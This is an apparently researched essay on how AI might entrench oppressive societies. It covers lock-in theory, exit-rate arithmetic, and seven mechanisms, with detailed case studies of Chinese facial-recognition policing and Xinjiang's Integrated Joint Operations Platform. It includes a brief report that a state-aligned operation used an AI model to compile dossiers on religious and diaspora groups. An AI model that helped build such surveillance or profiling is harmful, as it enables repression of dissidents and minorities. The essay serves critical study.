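# How AI could entrench bad societies: seven mechanisms and their dynamics

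## What it means for AI to entrench a bad society

Artificial intelligence (AI) gives governments, employers and rich families new ways to watch, sort, persuade and replace other people. Some writers on the long-term future worry that these tools could make an oppressive or unjust social order last longer. Dictatorships are the usual example, but the worry extends to workplaces where software directs staff and to societies where only some people can afford to enhance themselves or their children.

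In an imaginary country, the government bans opposition parties and jails its critics. Its opponents meet in private flats, and the secret police have too few officers to follow them all. Then the police buy software that identifies faces in street-camera footage and lists who visits whom. Ten years later, the government is still in power. Saying that AI has entrenched a bad society here means claiming three things: the society is bad, it lasts, and AI is the reason it lasts.

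Some of these claims can easily be true without the others. The Khmer Rouge murdered roughly a quarter of Cambodia's population but ruled for only about four years, according to an overview of long-lived totalitarianism by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. The Kim family has ruled North Korea for more than 76 years without AI. So if a cruel regime has lasted and uses a lot of cameras, that doesn't show that the cameras helped it last. The third claim, that AI helped, needs a comparison with the same country without the software. Such comparisons are hard to find, partly because secure governments with money to spend are also the most likely to buy the software.

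### Lock-in and entrenchment

The most lasting cases are commonly called lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines a feature of the world as locked in at some moment if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards, so that few outcomes keep a non-trivial probability. The uncertainty is that of a hypothetical, hyper-informed observer who has seen the histories of millions of similar civilisations but must still treat things like the weather as random. Human extinction counts as a lock-in event on this definition, as would a wave of space settlement in which independent groups set off in different directions and could never coordinate again.

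In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord says lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because it depends on who is supposed to be making the change and what options they have. Suppose a state hands its courts to machines designed to have a strong dislike of constitutional amendments. The machines could physically allow an amendment, but they never will. It is unclear whether this makes the constitution impossible to change, but an amendment has clearly become very improbable. The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar point in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), where he argues that rulers who could change course but won't are among the central cases "lock-in" should cover.

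MacAskill calls the 2023 definition the best he knows, but it has weaknesses. Those who proposed it concede that it does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze society from the settled view of a thoughtful society that remains open to argument. MacAskill adds that it has no sharp boundary, since nobody has said how much uncertainty is "notable", and he prefers to speak of persistent path-dependence. The definition rightly does not require lock-in to be bad. *Here Are The Pathways*, an essay on lock-in risks, uses "lock-in" for a feature of the world, "typically a negative element of human culture", that becomes stable for centuries or longer. That is reasonable in a list of dangers, but it makes it easy to infer that something is bad because it will last.

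"Lock-in" is also too strong a term for most real cases. Finnveden and colleagues have in mind effects that last millions of years. Software that helped a dictatorship survive for forty years instead of twenty would ruin many lives but fall far short of lock-in. Entrenchment is the broader term, covering any change that makes an existing social order less likely to end, with lock-in as the extreme form.

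### Why past regimes ended

Whether AI can entrench a regime depends on what would otherwise bring it down. Finnveden and colleagues discuss four sources of instability in the history of sovereign states.

Foreign intervention is the most visible. Germany's defeat in the Second World War ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years, and the Aztec empire had lasted about a century when Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded it. Outsiders can also unsettle a state without conquering it. Japan had almost completely suppressed the use of guns during its long isolation, but its government took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

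The next source is ageing and death. A new leader may want different things from the old one, and in a democracy the electorate changes as younger generations replace older ones.

Technological and social change can favour new values. Agriculture brought larger groups of people together, which favoured hierarchical political organisation and probably made people more accepting of hierarchy. The printing press helped Protestantism spread.

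Finally, there is internal rebellion, which takes two forms. In one, people the state depends on, such as soldiers, launch a coup or stand aside while others do. In the other, the rebels are strong enough to win even though the state's supporters stay loyal.

This list may be incomplete, and its items may overlap. It is meant to show that past instability is weak evidence that stability is impossible, because each source of instability could disappear. A world government would have no foreign enemies. Medicine might end ageing. A civilisation that had already invented everything would no longer be disrupted by new inventions. Institutions run by artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human) would not need human supporters who might defect.

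The transition to this possible end state could be turbulent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to do research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. Judging by history, change that fast should topple governments faster than usual. Finnveden and colleagues make the same point and conclude that even leaders who only wanted to keep power and stay safe for the rest of their natural lives might have to make their institutions far more stable than before.

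### How much does a ruler's death matter?

Of the four sources, succession has produced the sharpest disagreement. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks it is decisive. In extracts from his chapter on totalitarianism, published by the economics site Econlib (2005), he observes that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived and asks whether this was "inherent or accidental". As evidence, he notes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives and began to move towards a market economy. Caplan (2010) later argued that a Stalin in Gorbachev's position would have murdered a few million people, starting with the active dissidents, and would still be in power.

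Caplan argues that a leader's death can soften a totalitarian regime because it hands power to people whom the outside world has already changed. A totalitarian state with free and richer neighbours must let its rising officials learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what the officials learn demoralises them. By the time they inherit power, they no longer quite believe in the system. A world government would have no neighbours and could train its heirs more safely, which is why Caplan fears it as well as any technology that solves the succession problem.

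Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to estimate how much longer dictators would rule if they did not age. He described the work in a podcast interview, Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*. Sandberg selected the most authoritarian leaders from databases of political leaders and fitted a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard statistical method for estimating how a characteristic (here the leader's age) changes the chance of losing power at any given time. When he modelled a world in which these leaders do not age, they ruled for about four more years on average, on top of roughly twelve. His explanation is that relatively few dictators die at home in bed, and most lose power to ambitious people around them, who would be no more patient with an ageless ruler.

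Sandberg's figure should be treated with some caution because it comes from a conversation, and Finnveden and colleagues still described the published results as forthcoming in 2023. It is also an average, so it doesn't rule out a few rulers who would have held on for centuries. Even so, it is based on measurements of many leaders, whereas Caplan reasons from a handful of famous ones.

Sandberg and Caplan are also partly addressing different questions. Sandberg estimated how long a leader keeps office, while Caplan is concerned with what the state does afterwards. These can differ greatly, as in China, where the Communist Party outlived Mao but much of his programme did not. *When Dictators Die* (2016), in the *Journal of Democracy*, considers a third outcome, whether the autocracy itself survives, and concludes that the deaths of the world's ageing autocrats will probably leave their systems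 in place. If so, ending ageing would do little to help autocracy survive, though it might do much to preserve one autocrat's version of it. Any claim that something "lasts" therefore needs to specify whether it refers to the leader's tenure, the state's policies or the autocracy itself.

### The exit rate

A single number makes such claims easier to compare. The exit rate, which statisticians call the hazard rate, is the chance per year that a regime or social order ends. Call it *h*, and suppose that it never changes. The regime lasts through the current year at least, if we count the year in which it ends. With probability 1 − *h* it then survives into the next year, where its prospects are exactly what they were before. Its expected duration *E* therefore satisfies *E* = 1 + (1 − *h*)*E*, which gives

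*E* = 1/*h*.

To illustrate with invented numbers, an exit rate of 5% a year gives an expected duration of 20 years, and halving the rate to 2.5% doubles the expected duration to 40 years. Individual regimes would vary widely around these averages. At 5% a year, about half would end within 14 years, while about 36% would last more than 20.

The same arithmetic shows roughly how far apart Caplan and Sandberg are. Wiblin and Harris report that Caplan put the chance that an ageless Stalin would still be ruling Russia at 80%. Stalin died in 1953, so Caplan's figure covers 65 more years of rule and implies an exit rate of about 0.34% a year. Sandberg's ageless dictators rule for some 16 years on average, which implies an exit rate of about 6% a year. At that rate, the chance of lasting another 65 years is under 2%. Some of the gap arises because Stalin, who had already killed his rivals, was not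 an average dictator.

That caveat points to a weakness in the formula, because real exit rates change over time. Sandberg found that a new dictator's risk of losing power starts high, falls as he gets rid of competitors, stays low for a time and then slowly rises. The most worrying case is an exit rate that keeps falling. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, calls this "lock-in escape velocity", in which a short period of entrenchment becomes a longer one because those in power can use the time they have gained to gain more. This is an amplifying feedback loop, a process whose result strengthens its own cause.

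If regimes have a constant 5% chance of ending each year, all of them eventually end. Suppose instead, purely as an illustration, that the chance starts at 5% and halves every ten years. Most regimes still fall, generally early on, but about 36% never do. This happens without a dramatic change in any single decade, which is one reason to take modest entrenchment seriously.

An AI tool entrenches a social order if it lowers the rate at which people escape that order. It may also make entry into the bad state more likely, for instance by giving an elected government powers that it would otherwise have lacked and may be tempted to use. Entry matters a great deal over long periods because, as Finnveden and colleagues point out, a society with a fixed chance each year of falling into a stable state will probably end up in one eventually. A tool can also raise the rate of escape. 80,000 Hours notes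 that new technology may help people share information and organise resistance.

### Stability can be good

A low exit rate is bad only when what lasts is bad. People who want basic human rights to survive for centuries also want a kind of stability, and Finnveden and colleagues argue that some stability may be necessary to stop bad values from becoming permanent. They think the most plausible option is an institution that resists all changes except a few kinds that people endorse, such as changes made through democratic voting or moral reflection. However, building one might require some of the same methods that a tyrant would use.

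Democracies already work a little like this, in that a constitution with a very low exit rate can keep the exit rate of presidents high. Jacob Nyrup, of the University of Oslo, reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55. He attributes the difference to the regular turnover that democratic institutions cause.

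### Seven mechanisms

AI could plausibly entrench a bad society by at least seven routes:

- State surveillance uses cameras and facial recognition to identify and find people, which could make it harder for opponents to meet unseen.
- Predictive policing of dissent combines records about individuals and flags some of them for attention before they have done anything.
- Automated censorship uses language models to find and remove forbidden speech on a scale that human censors could not manage.
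- Automated propaganda uses conversational AI to argue a ruler's case with each citizen separately.
- Algorithmic management lets employers assign, monitor, evaluate, pay and discipline workers by software, which could weaken the workers' power to bargain.
- Cognitive enhancement, through embryo selection or privileged access to strong AI, could let one class pull away from the rest and pass its lead on to its children.
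- Replacing soldiers, officials and workers with machines could free a ruler from the people whose cooperation the regime now needs.

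## State surveillance: facial recognition in Chinese policing

China is one of the best-studied cases of a government using AI to watch its people, partly because its police buy much of their software through contracts that researchers can read. In August 2018, for example, a city police department in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang ordered a facial-recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

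*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) uses thousands of such contracts to test whether AI and autocracy strengthen each other. It argues that unrest leads local police to buy facial recognition software, which then reduces later unrest. The purchases also help the suppliers write more software, which could make the police even more effective. If every step holds, this amplifying feedback loop entrenches the Chinese government. However, the evidence is much better for some steps than for others, and the research doesn't measure how long a regime lasts.

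### How facial recognition can suppress protest

Facial-recognition software compares faces in camera footage of a crowd with stored photographs and gives the police names, including the names of people they had no earlier reason to notice. The police can then find the organisers before the next gathering. This is preventive repression, which stops opponents from organising rather than punishing them after they act.

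Identification also makes protesting riskier. A large crowd normally protects its members, because the police can't arrest everyone on the spot. If officers can identify people from footage later, each protester has to face them alone, and some people who expect this will stay at home. The rights group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) reports that police summoned the filmmaker Zhou Zijie after he returned to China and questioned him about his footage of protests overseas. The footage was his own and not from street cameras, but fear of such questioning deters people in the same way.

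Facial recognition can also let a small police force do more. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired significantly fewer officers in the year after they bought it, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021), surveillance makes repression more precise and cheaper, and lets a government prevent revolt with less public spending to keep people content. Citizens could then lose some of the benefits that governments used to provide to head off protest.

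One result in *AI-tocracy* suggests that seeing cameras isn't enough to deter unrest. When cameras were counted regardless of their software, prefectures (the administrative level below the province) that had bought many high-resolution ones had no less unrest afterwards. Cameras seemed to reduce unrest only alongside facial recognition, which fits the idea that much of the effect comes from identifying people.

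### Do protests lead police to buy more?

To measure unrest, Beraja and colleagues used GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news reports. They found 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020. Their broad definition of unrest includes protests, public demands such as calls for a change of policy, and threats, for instance to start a boycott. In the average prefecture, threats make up nearly half the events and protests only about a quarter.

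The data on purchases come from 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019, matched with a list of 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms. Police and other public-security bodies awarded 28,023 contracts to these firms.

More unrest in a prefecture was followed by more purchases in the next quarter. An increase in unrest of one standard deviation went with an increase in purchases of about 0.2 standard deviations. Based on the averages and spreads the economists report, this works out to roughly 0.7 of an extra contract after 18 more events. Purchases were only slightly higher just before unrest, and the effect faded after a quarter, so the police seem to have been reacting to unrest rather than preparing for it.

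Something else could still have caused both the unrest and the software purchases. A factory closure, for example, might bring people onto the streets and also change local government spending. The economists therefore looked at changes in unrest caused by the weather. They reasoned that a thunderstorm can keep people at home but gives the police no separate reason to buy software three months later. This instrumental-variable method uses an outside source of variation, here the weather, to test whether one thing causes another.

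The study used a statistical procedure to select, from 18 weather measurements such as rain, wind and visibility, the combinations that best predicted unrest. It also included whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China on the same day, because weather is unlikely to affect unrest when nobody is planning a protest. Using these predictions of unrest raised the estimated effect on purchases to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

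The larger figure is less secure because it depends on how the procedure randomly divides the data. When the economists repeated it with 100 different random starting points, the median estimate was 0.24. Weather alone also did not strongly predict unrest. Much of the prediction came from combining weather with unrest elsewhere, so the method relies partly on politics as well as weather. This step of the loop still looks fairly solid, since the simple and weather-based estimates point the same way and police also bought more cameras after unrest.

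### Does the software reduce later unrest?

This question is harder to answer because police buy software where there has been unrest, and unrest tends to recur in the same places. A simple comparison could therefore make the software look useless or even harmful. MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, a summary of the research, quotes the economists as saying they "cannot directly estimate the effect" on unrest.

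Weather that favoured unrest produced less of it in prefectures that already had a lot of facial recognition. In a prefecture with an average amount, weather that was one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where the police had one standard deviation more software, the increase was about 0.69, a quarter smaller. Where they had built up both software and cameras, the increase was less than half as large as in the average prefecture.

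The economists checked several other explanations. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside public security did not have this effect, so the finding probably wasn't just a result of well-run prefectures adopting new technology. Past unrest did not weaken the effect of the weather, and the result held when they accounted for police hiring. But although the weather is close to random, the amount of software police buy is not, and a force that buys a great deal of facial recognition may have become more repressive in other ways at the same time. The basic estimate also narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level, but is significant once the economists account for differences in population.

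The "quarter" refers to the extra unrest that favourable weather brings, not to unrest as a whole. In average weather, a standard deviation more software was associated with a fall in unrest of less than a hundredth of a standard deviation. So the results suggest that facial recognition reduces peaks in unrest, but they give little sign that it lowers the average. This is a narrower finding than "AI suppresses dissent", though it could matter a great deal to a government that fears large protests more than small ones.

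### What the suppliers gain

In the other half of the loop, police purchases improve the technology. A facial-recognition firm that works for the police gets money and may get access to huge amounts of footage. The firm can also use that footage to train products for shops or offices, because the same data can be used many times.

Beraja and colleagues counted the software products that firms registered with the government before and after their first "politically motivated" contract. They defined such a contract as one for public security in a prefecture where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. Two years after the contract, firms had produced about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, a rise of 48.6%. About five of these were for commercial customers. Firms with such contracts were also 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting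 than similar firms whose first contract came from another part of government. This is a large difference because very few of the firms exported at all.

Part of the gain may come from winning any kind of government contract. When the economists compared police contractors with firms that won other government contracts in places with similar levels of unrest, the police contractors still produced almost 10 more products. Adjusting for the size of the firm and the contract reduced the difference to about four, which was no longer clearly distinguishable from zero. The economists think this adjustment removes some of the effect they want to measure, because police money helps firms partly through bigger contracts. When they used unrest predicted from the weather, the difference was also about four, but statistically significant.

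The number of products is a rough measure of progress, because the economists describe most of them as small inventions and more registered software isn't necessarily better at stopping protests. They show that police purchases are followed by more software, and that prefectures with more software have smaller surges of unrest, but not that the extra software following police purchases strengthens the effect on unrest, which an amplifying loop would require.

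Autocracy can also hold back innovation. Karpa and colleagues described a similar loop in 2021, in which surveillance produces data, data improves AI, and better AI improves surveillance. They weighed this against the long-standing argument that censorship and repression restrict the flow of information and make scientists less creative. In their view, the outcome depends on whether AI progress comes mainly from large datasets or from new ideas.

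### The loop as a model

Two equations are enough to show how such a loop behaves. Let *U* be the number of protests in a year and *S* the stock of surveillance equipment. There would be *u*₀ protests without surveillance, and each unit of equipment prevents *a* of them:

*U* = *u*₀ − *aS*.

A fraction *d* of the equipment wears out or becomes obsolete each year, and the police buy *b* new units for every protest. Next year's stock is therefore

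*S*′ = (1 − *d*)*S* + *bU*.

The stock stops changing when purchases exactly replace what wears out, so that *bU* = *dS*, or *S* = *bU*/*d*. Putting this into the first equation gives *U* = *u*₀ − (*ab*/*d*)*U*, and so the number of protests in the steady state is

*U*\* = *u*₀/(1 + *ab*/*d*).

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there would be 100 protests a year without surveillance, each unit of equipment prevents half a protest a year, the police buy 0.2 units per protest, and a tenth of the equipment wears out each year. Then *ab*/*d* = 1, and protests settle at 50 a year. If the police start with no equipment, the gap between the number of protests and 50 shrinks by a fifth each year, so protests fall from 100 to 90 after one year, 82 after two and about 55 after ten.

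This loop damps itself because protests lead to purchases, which reduce protests and so give the police less reason to buy. The model can swing wildly if the police react strongly enough to push *d* + *ab* above 2, but here it is only 0.2. Regular purchases that don't depend on unrest would lower the steady state without changing the damping. With 5 extra units a year, the example settles at 37.5 protests. The steady state rises when people have more to complain about. Without regular purchases, doubling *u*₀ doubles *U*\* from 50 to 100.

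Innovation changes the picture, because it raises *a*, the number of protests that each unit prevents. The table keeps the other invented numbers the same:

| Protests prevented per unit (*a*) | Protests in the steady state | Equipment in the steady state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 33 | 67 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 |
| 4 | 11 | 22 |

A single improvement in the technology lowers protests to a new steady level, so they approach zero only if the technology keeps improving. Suppose that *a* rises only when the police buy equipment, in proportion to how much they buy. As protests fall, the police buy less and the technology improves more slowly. Once *a* is large, yearly purchases are about *du*₀/*a*, so *a* grows roughly with the square root of time. If protests took ten years to fall to some low level, they would take about forty years in total to fall to half that level.

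A feedback loop that depends on unrest slows down as it reduces unrest. But if shops, banks and foreign buyers also pay for better facial recognition, *a* can keep rising even when there is little unrest. This makes the commercial software described in *AI-tocracy* more important for entrenchment than the software written for the police.

The model assumes that each unit of equipment prevents the same number of protests in good times and bad. The weather results instead suggest that equipment makes surges in protest smaller but has little effect on the average number. A government could therefore face many small protests for years even as it became safer from large ones.

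### From fewer protests to a longer-lived regime

Fewer protests do not necessarily mean a lower exit rate. The first difficulty is that nobody knows how many protests there are, because news reports miss most of them and censors remove evidence of many others. Freedom House, an American non-profit that monitors political freedom, counts protests in China using several kinds of source. Its *China Dissent Monitor 2025* (2026) records 5,343 events in 2025, 44% more than in 2024. Freedom House also examined 2,970 posts about protests on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and found that two-thirds had been deleted.

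A year later, Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) counted 846 events from April to June, 45% fewer than in the same months of 2025. But in February the government had ordered platforms to remove content that "incites negative feelings", and Freedom House thinks this probably explains much of the fall. Its preliminary estimate is that protest posts on Douyin dropped by half. Anyone who took the lower count at face value could therefore mistake an effect of censorship for an effect of policing.

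The Monitor estimates that the true total is about 100,000 collective protests a year, according to a Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *自由之家：中國第3季爆發近千起抗議事件* (2026). GDELT's 9,267 events over seven years come to about 1,300 a year, and many of those were threats or demands. Such a small sample would not bias the results if it missed the same share of protests everywhere, but the police forces with the best surveillance may also be the best at keeping protests out of the news. Beraja and colleagues reply that the authorities have generally not censored reports of local unrest, and that they got similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are. This defence is reasonable for 2014 to 2020 but would be weaker for 2026.

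People in a heavily watched city may also take their complaint to the next prefecture. Comparing the two places will then make surveillance seem to reduce protest, even though the total hasn't changed. Others take their complaints to Beijing. According to 聯合新聞網, the authorities detained petitioners there and sent them home throughout October 2026, and had cleared nearly all of them from the city by the time of a major Communist Party meeting at the end of the month. The government evidently still relied heavily on conventional policing.

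Not all protests threaten a government. Freedom House found that homeowners led 36% of the protests between April and June 2026, often in disputes with property managers, while workers led 24%. Most people demanding unpaid wages aren't trying to overthrow the Communist Party. Preventing such protests might do little to help the party survive and could hurt it, since leaders in Beijing learn from local unrest which officials are failing.

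*AI-tocracy* can't show whether facial recognition prevents nationwide protests. It compares prefectures with one another within each quarter, deliberately removing anything that affects the whole country equally. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of local software, but a national government has most reason to fear a crisis that angers everyone at once.

Such a crisis came in late 2022, when surveillance was already extensive and protest already common. The Washington Times (2022) reported that Freedom House had recorded 668 protest events between June and September, 95% of which involved offline action, and that some protesters had won concessions from companies and local officials. In November, people in several cities demonstrated against the government's COVID-19 restrictions, many holding up blank sheets of paper. The government dropped most of the restrictions the following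 month.

The protests show that facial recognition had not made nationwide protest impossible, but they don't show how much it suppressed protest, because nobody knows how many more people would have come out without it or how long the protests would have lasted. The government also survived, after giving way on the policy. Surveillance might therefore be poor at preventing the first night of a national protest but good at preventing later nights, once the police have had time to identify people.

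Even a large fall in the risk of a popular uprising might not add many years to a regime, because rulers also face coups by insiders, and street cameras offer less protection against those. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regime has an exit rate of 5% a year, with 1 percentage point from uprisings and 4 from everything else. If surveillance halves the risk of an uprising, the exit rate falls to 4.5% and the regime's expected duration rises from 20 years to about 22. If uprisings accounted for 4 of the 5 points, the same halving would raise it to about 33 years. Research on facial recognition and local unrest doesn't establish which example is closer to China's case. The economists say they don't yet attribute China's stability mainly to AI.

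### Newer tools and their export

The contracts in *AI-tocracy* end in 2019, and Chinese police have since bought more than facial recognition. A Tibet Watch study of police tenders, described in HRIC (2026), found that the authorities had deployed fleets of drones across Tibet for "stability maintenance", especially in areas prone to protest. The study documents 12 contracts for equipment from the drone maker DJI, worth about 24.8 million yuan. HRIC has also raised concerns about the Hong Kong government's plan for an "AI City Brain" that would connect with police platforms. It also mentions a disclosure by the AI company Anthropic that an operation aligned with the Chinese state had used its Claude model to compile dossiers on religious and diaspora groups.

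The dossiers may point to a bigger change than the drones. Facial recognition identifies who was in the street, but somebody still has to read the files to work out what the person has been doing. A language model can do much of that reading. Using such records to flag people in advance raises separate problems, which belong with predictive policing. So far these reports are evidence of what the authorities buy and use, not of any effect on unrest.

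The technology has also spread abroad. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China had the most export deals, with 250, followed by the United States with 215. Chinese exports went disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies, while American exports showed no such bias.

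Those governments were especially likely to buy from China in years of domestic unrest. The unrest probably prompted the purchases, because the governments' imports had not been rising beforehand and they did not buy more of China's other advanced technology in the same years. This link from unrest to purchases is the first half of the Chinese loop, at the level of whole countries. The exports also give suppliers income that doesn't depend on protest in China, which in the model would help *a* keep rising.

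The purchases coincided with a wider decline in the buyers' political institutions, but this doesn't show that the software caused it. A president trying to escape the control of courts and parliament may buy cameras as part of the same plan, and might have succeeded without them. The economists describe the imports as one part of a wider effort to consolidate control. They note that a technology developed for one autocracy could push weak democracies elsewhere towards autocracy. If so, exports would help create bad societies as well as keep existing ones in place.

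In October 2026, HRIC reported that China's commerce ministry had proposed restricting or banning exports of 40 technologies. The proposal would ban exports of AI models trained on sensitive national data, which could stop China from exporting some of the most capable surveillance systems, depending on how officials apply the rule.

### Surveillance in democracies

Democracies also buy surveillance AI. In the trade data, the average mature democracy had about 18 import deals for it, compared with 8 to 9 for the average autocracy or weak democracy. Yet Beraja and colleagues found no erosion of electoral institutions in mature democracies that bought from China. The same kind of equipment can evidently have different political effects depending on a country's courts, newspapers and elections.

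It is less clear how well those protections work in practice. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems, including British police vans with live facial recognition, the number-plate readers that the company Flock Safety supplies in the United States, and systems in China and Russia. They traced each system from the original idea through purchase and testing to oversight and daily use. They found many of the same features enabling authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. They had expected these features to differ greatly between the two.

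One was that law enforcement used administrative data the state had gathered for other purposes. Another was that human oversight existed on paper, but the people using the system didn't follow the rules. Sania and colleagues also argue that a decentralised system isn't necessarily safer than a central one. A central system run by a security ministry may escape formal oversight, but when responsibility is split between a supplier and many users, each can treat misuse as somebody else's problem.

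The comparison can't show how often these features lead to abuse. Sania and colleagues chose systems they could find enough public information about in English, and they set aside differences in scale, purpose and impact. They also use "authoritarianism" for a set of practices that can occur under any government, so a British van and a Chinese policing platform can both enable it but differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

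In a mature democracy, voters can still remove the current government, so the main risk from these systems is probably that a later government could use them to stay in power against voters' wishes. It would inherit cameras, databases and trained staff, and could begin using them against its opponents before anyone had time to dismantle the systems.

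## Predicting dissent: the Xinjiang policing platform

Predictive policing is meant to identify opponents before they protest. One of the best-documented attempts is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police data system in Xinjiang. This region of north-western China is home to the Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim people.

Riots broke out in Xinjiang in July 2009, and hundreds of people died. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, reports that officials blamed the police for failing to identify separatists and extremists beforehand. Police databases weren't connected, so the regional government set out to combine them with records from banks, railways and phone companies. A mass crackdown began in late 2016. By credible estimates, up to one million of the region's roughly 13 million Uyghurs and other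 Turkic Muslims were in "political education" camps.

That last figure comes from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), the fullest account of how the platform works. The rights group obtained a copy of the mobile app that officials use to exchange information with the platform, and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. They had no password, so they reconstructed what they could of the app's screens from the source code. This revealed the instructions officers receive through the app, but the central system remained "largely a black box".

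### What the platform collected and flagged

The platform links its records to each person's national identity number. Cameras and checkpoints record people's movements, and devices called "wifi sniffers" collect the unique addresses of nearby phones and computers. Drivers have to swipe an identity card to buy petrol, so the platform can check whether the person filling the tank is the car's registered owner. It also uses data from parcel deliveries and electricity meters. Officials enter much of the rest during home visits, including people's height, blood type, bank account and religious status.

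The app marks 36 "person types" for special attention. Some involve religious activity, such as going on pilgrimage to Mecca without permission or collecting money for a mosque "with enthusiasm". Many others have no obvious connection to religion or violence. Officers are told to look out for people who have stopped using a smartphone, rarely use their front door or have more children than the law allows. The app also treats 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many of the virtual private networks that people use to get around censorship.

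A flag normally starts an investigation. If a household uses an unusual amount of electricity, for example, the platform sends an officer the meter reading and the dates. The officer visits and picks an explanation from a menu that includes new appliances, renovation, farming and "no explanation". The officer then records whether the police should investigate further. The app also scores officials on how well they complete such tasks, so they are under surveillance too.

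Checkpoints can restrict where people already on a police list can go. Human Rights Watch interviewed a man it calls Alim, who had spent several weeks in police detention. He moved around freely for a week after his release, until an alarm went off as he entered a shopping centre. The police told him that they updated the list every day and that he had better stay at home. This kind of preventive repression takes little police work, since nobody had to follow Alim or charge him with anything.

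### One week in June 2017

The China Cables, a set of leaked government documents, include the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *“Integrated Joint Operation Platform” Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), which covers four prefectures in southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June 2017. In that week the platform sent local officials the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons". Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64%, to "education and training", the government's term for the camps. They placed 706 in criminal detention and 2,096 under preventive surveillance, and reported that they could not detain another 5,508 for the time being.

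The numbers are not exact. In the English translation, the four prefectures' flags add up to 24,612, but the outcomes account for only 23,993 people, although the figures for the camps do add up. Multiplying the week's figures by 52 to get an annual total would be a mistake, because the week fell during a campaign of mass arrests and the same person could have been flagged more than once.

The bulletin also shows how messy the data were. Some people on the list had moved away, some phones were registered in false names, and in some cases someone else was still using the documents of a person who had died. The command treated people who were hard to check as an even greater danger, rather than telling officials to ignore doubtful flags.

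A leaked spreadsheet from Aksu, one of the four prefectures, gives reasons for individual detentions. Human Rights Watch (2020) examined it and believes it is authentic. It names more than 2,000 people whom the platform apparently flagged and officials then sent to camps between mid-2016 and late 2018. One woman's entry mentions "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number, which her sister answered when researchers called it.

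The authorities gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for detaining about 10% of the people on the Aksu list, but did not accuse any of them of committing, plotting or supporting violence. About four in five of this group were detained because of a relative. The list shows that a flag for ordinary, lawful behaviour could be enough to put someone in a camp. Since it includes only people whom officials detained, it can't show how many flags they dismissed.

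### Rules and learned predictions

The platform's builders promised to predict terrorism, but much of what Human Rights Watch found in the app consisted of simpler rules. One rule, for example, flagged drivers for investigation if they weren't the registered owner of the car. Other leaked bulletins describe similar searches. *Bulletin No. 9* (2017) reports 4,122 people who had used the same identity card to open and close an account at least three times. *Bulletin No. 2* (2017) counts 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas. An ordinary database can produce both lists once an official has decided that such people are suspicious.

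Scores can make rules look more scientific than they are. Kang describes a 100-point scale on which people lost points for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55, or just being Uyghur. Adding up these deductions gives each person a precise score, but the score can't be trusted to predict trouble unless somebody has checked that people with low scores go on to cause it.

A learned prediction starts from that check. The software receives records of many people and what they later did, and finds which combinations of facts tended to precede an outcome. It can then estimate the probability of that outcome for someone new. It isn't clear whether the central platform does this. Sania and colleagues include it in their comparison, which required credible evidence of machine learning or another advanced statistical method. The app uses facial recognition, a product of machine learning, to check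 that a face matches an identity card, not to forecast what the person will do.

Learning to predict dissent is also especially hard in a place like Xinjiang. If the police detain a man because the software predicts he will organise a protest, nobody finds out whether he would have done so. The software could learn from past detentions instead, but it would then learn whom the police tend to detain. Arrests made to meet a quota would distort even these records, and people who hide their opinions make the data still less reliable.

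The suppliers were less cautious and told officials their software was perfect, according to Nureli Abliz, an engineer who worked for the Xinjiang government and whom Kang quotes. Officers heard that "computers cannot lie". But emails from Landasoft, a Chinese company whose software Kang says powered the platform, show its engineers rushing to fix a bug so that hundreds of people wrongly rated high-risk could be released. Human Rights Watch names a different supplier, a subsidiary of the state-owned military contractor CETC. The two companies may have provided different parts.

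### Why most flags would be wrong

Even software much better than Xinjiang's would make many mistakes, because serious organisers are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of a country's 10 million adults are organising against the government, and that the software flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 organisers, miss 100, and wrongly flag 99,990 other people, so more than 99% of its flags would be wrong.

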